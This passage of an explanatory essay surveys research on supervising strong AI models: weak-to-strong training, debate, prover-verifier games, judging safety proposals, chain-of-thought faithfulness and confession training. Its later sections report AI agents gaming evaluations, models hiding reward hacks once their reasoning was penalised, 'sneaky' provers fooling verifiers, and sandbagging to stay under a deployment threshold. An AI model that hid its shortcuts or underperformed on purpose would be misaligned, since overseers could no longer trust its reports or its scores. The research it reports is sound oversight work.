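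Models can also fail to state information even when nobody has trained them to hide it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), models graded the evidence for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. A simple classifier recovered the evidence's strength from the models' internal representations, but the models' stated grades did not reflect it. The classifier was trained on correctly graded examples, so the models may have contained the information without being able to use it.

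Research on weak supervision tests transfer through a model's answers. A weak model labels the training questions, a strong model learns from those labels, and researchers calculate

$$\text{share of gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{trained on weak labels}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{trained on true labels}}-A_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model reaches 90% with true labels, reaching 75% with weak labels recovers half the gap. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They added a term to the loss that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. It came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, so it had not simply copied its teacher's mistakes.

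More recently, Anthropic gave the problem to two human researchers and to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), the humans recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents recovered 97% in five days for $18,000. In the example above, the humans' method would reach about 67% accuracy and the agents' about 89%. Intelligibberish also reports that the agents gamed evaluations, so the 97% may overstate how well their methods would work elsewhere.

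Measuring the recovered gap also requires true labels. Researchers who have them can try many methods and keep the best. For claims that nobody can check, they have to choose a method using questions with known answers and hope that it transfers. Weak models are also imperfect substitutes for human graders. Pretraining text contains many human mistakes, so a strong model may predict and copy those more easily than a small model's mistakes.

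*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make transfer more likely by training a model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. After training, the developer asks for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The model might extend the pattern beyond the levels it has seen, or it might only imitate the best evaluator from training.

Transfer can also be partial. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, it got better at ranking its factual answers but remained far too confident in them.

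### Debate and prover-verifier training

Other methods help the grader check more. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses the winner. Suppose one debater says a library opened in 1931 and quotes a plaque. The other quotes council minutes from 1933 approving the contract to build it. The judge might never have found the minutes, but can easily see that they rule out 1931.

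If the debater with the true answer wins with probability $w$, rewarding the winner favours truth only when $w>0.5$, so true claims have to be easier to defend than false ones. This is plausible when a false claim depends on other false claims and the opponent needs to expose only one of them. It can fail if a long argument contains an error that neither debater can locate, or if the truth takes much longer to explain than the falsehood. Debate also cannot replace missing evidence. If the library's records have burned and no other source gives the date, neither debater can cite evidence for it.

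In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could show the judges verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. These conditions suit debate because a short quotation can often settle a question about a story. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weak models as judges and found that debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without this information gap, such as mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

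Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would not solve their problem even if it worked as intended. Debaters can pass on only what people can come to understand, and explaining everything a model has learned may take far more computation than training the model did.

Prover-verifier training is meant to make answers easier to check. In a 2024 study by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, a strong model called the prover solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier judged whether each solution was right. Training rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, using the answer key. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately.

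Training only for correctness made solutions less readable. People made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from heavily optimised models as from less optimised ones. Prover-verifier training avoided this but gained less accuracy than training for correctness alone. It also needs an answer key throughout, so using it for uncheckable claims would again depend on the training transferring from claims that can be checked.

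### How weak a judge can be

A judge can use an argument only if it can tell which considerations matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability on proposals for AI safety research, which often concern risks from systems that do not exist yet. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a model has to choose the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

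The researchers often disagreed too. They scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% for revised preferences in which they reported strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points, and estimated agreement on the final pairs at 77%.

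The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on other tasks.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, matching the researchers on 69%. If those pairs are part of the 92, it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

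The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a pair might have come from different people. Only 50 of the pairs had another researcher who had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%. Neither figure measures how often the experts are right, because their preferences are predictions about research that nobody has done yet.

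AI systems have had more success with safety problems where results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced all ten.

As with errors in an answer key, consistent mistakes by such a judge would do more harm than random ones, which would mainly slow training. If the judge overvalues proposals that closely follow the prompt, training will produce more of them, whether or not they lead to better research.

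### Reports about the model's own conduct

A model may have evidence about its own conduct that the grader lacks, but it does not always disclose that evidence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers could check this only because they had planted the hints.

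Penalising bad conduct can make models less open about it. When Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, it described a small, earlier training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

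The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways to score well without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as finding that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often.

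If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, the model mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the training was working.

Confession training lets a model admit a shortcut without losing reward. OpenAI announced the method in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). When prompted after answering, the model writes a separate report that lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and this does not affect the reward for the answer. The model therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

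The judge does not need an answer key, but a model could try to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier. On a hard programming task, for example, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, a denial may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model can easily show how it cheated. Honesty then earns more reward if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time.

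A test of this idea used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers. But the same judge also graded the model's confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, because the judge could tell from an admission exactly what to check.

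In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, confession training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour and to say that it had made them fail an objective. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Models often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that they had done this to stay below the limit.

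The argument for confessions is weaker when a shortcut leaves no evidence. If the judge is equally likely to accept an admission and a denial, the reward does not favour either, as with the two reporters in the vault. Barak and colleagues also found that models were less likely to confess accurately when they had failed because they were confused. A model might admit that it named 1931 without looking anything up, but if it believes the date is right, it will not know of an error to confess.
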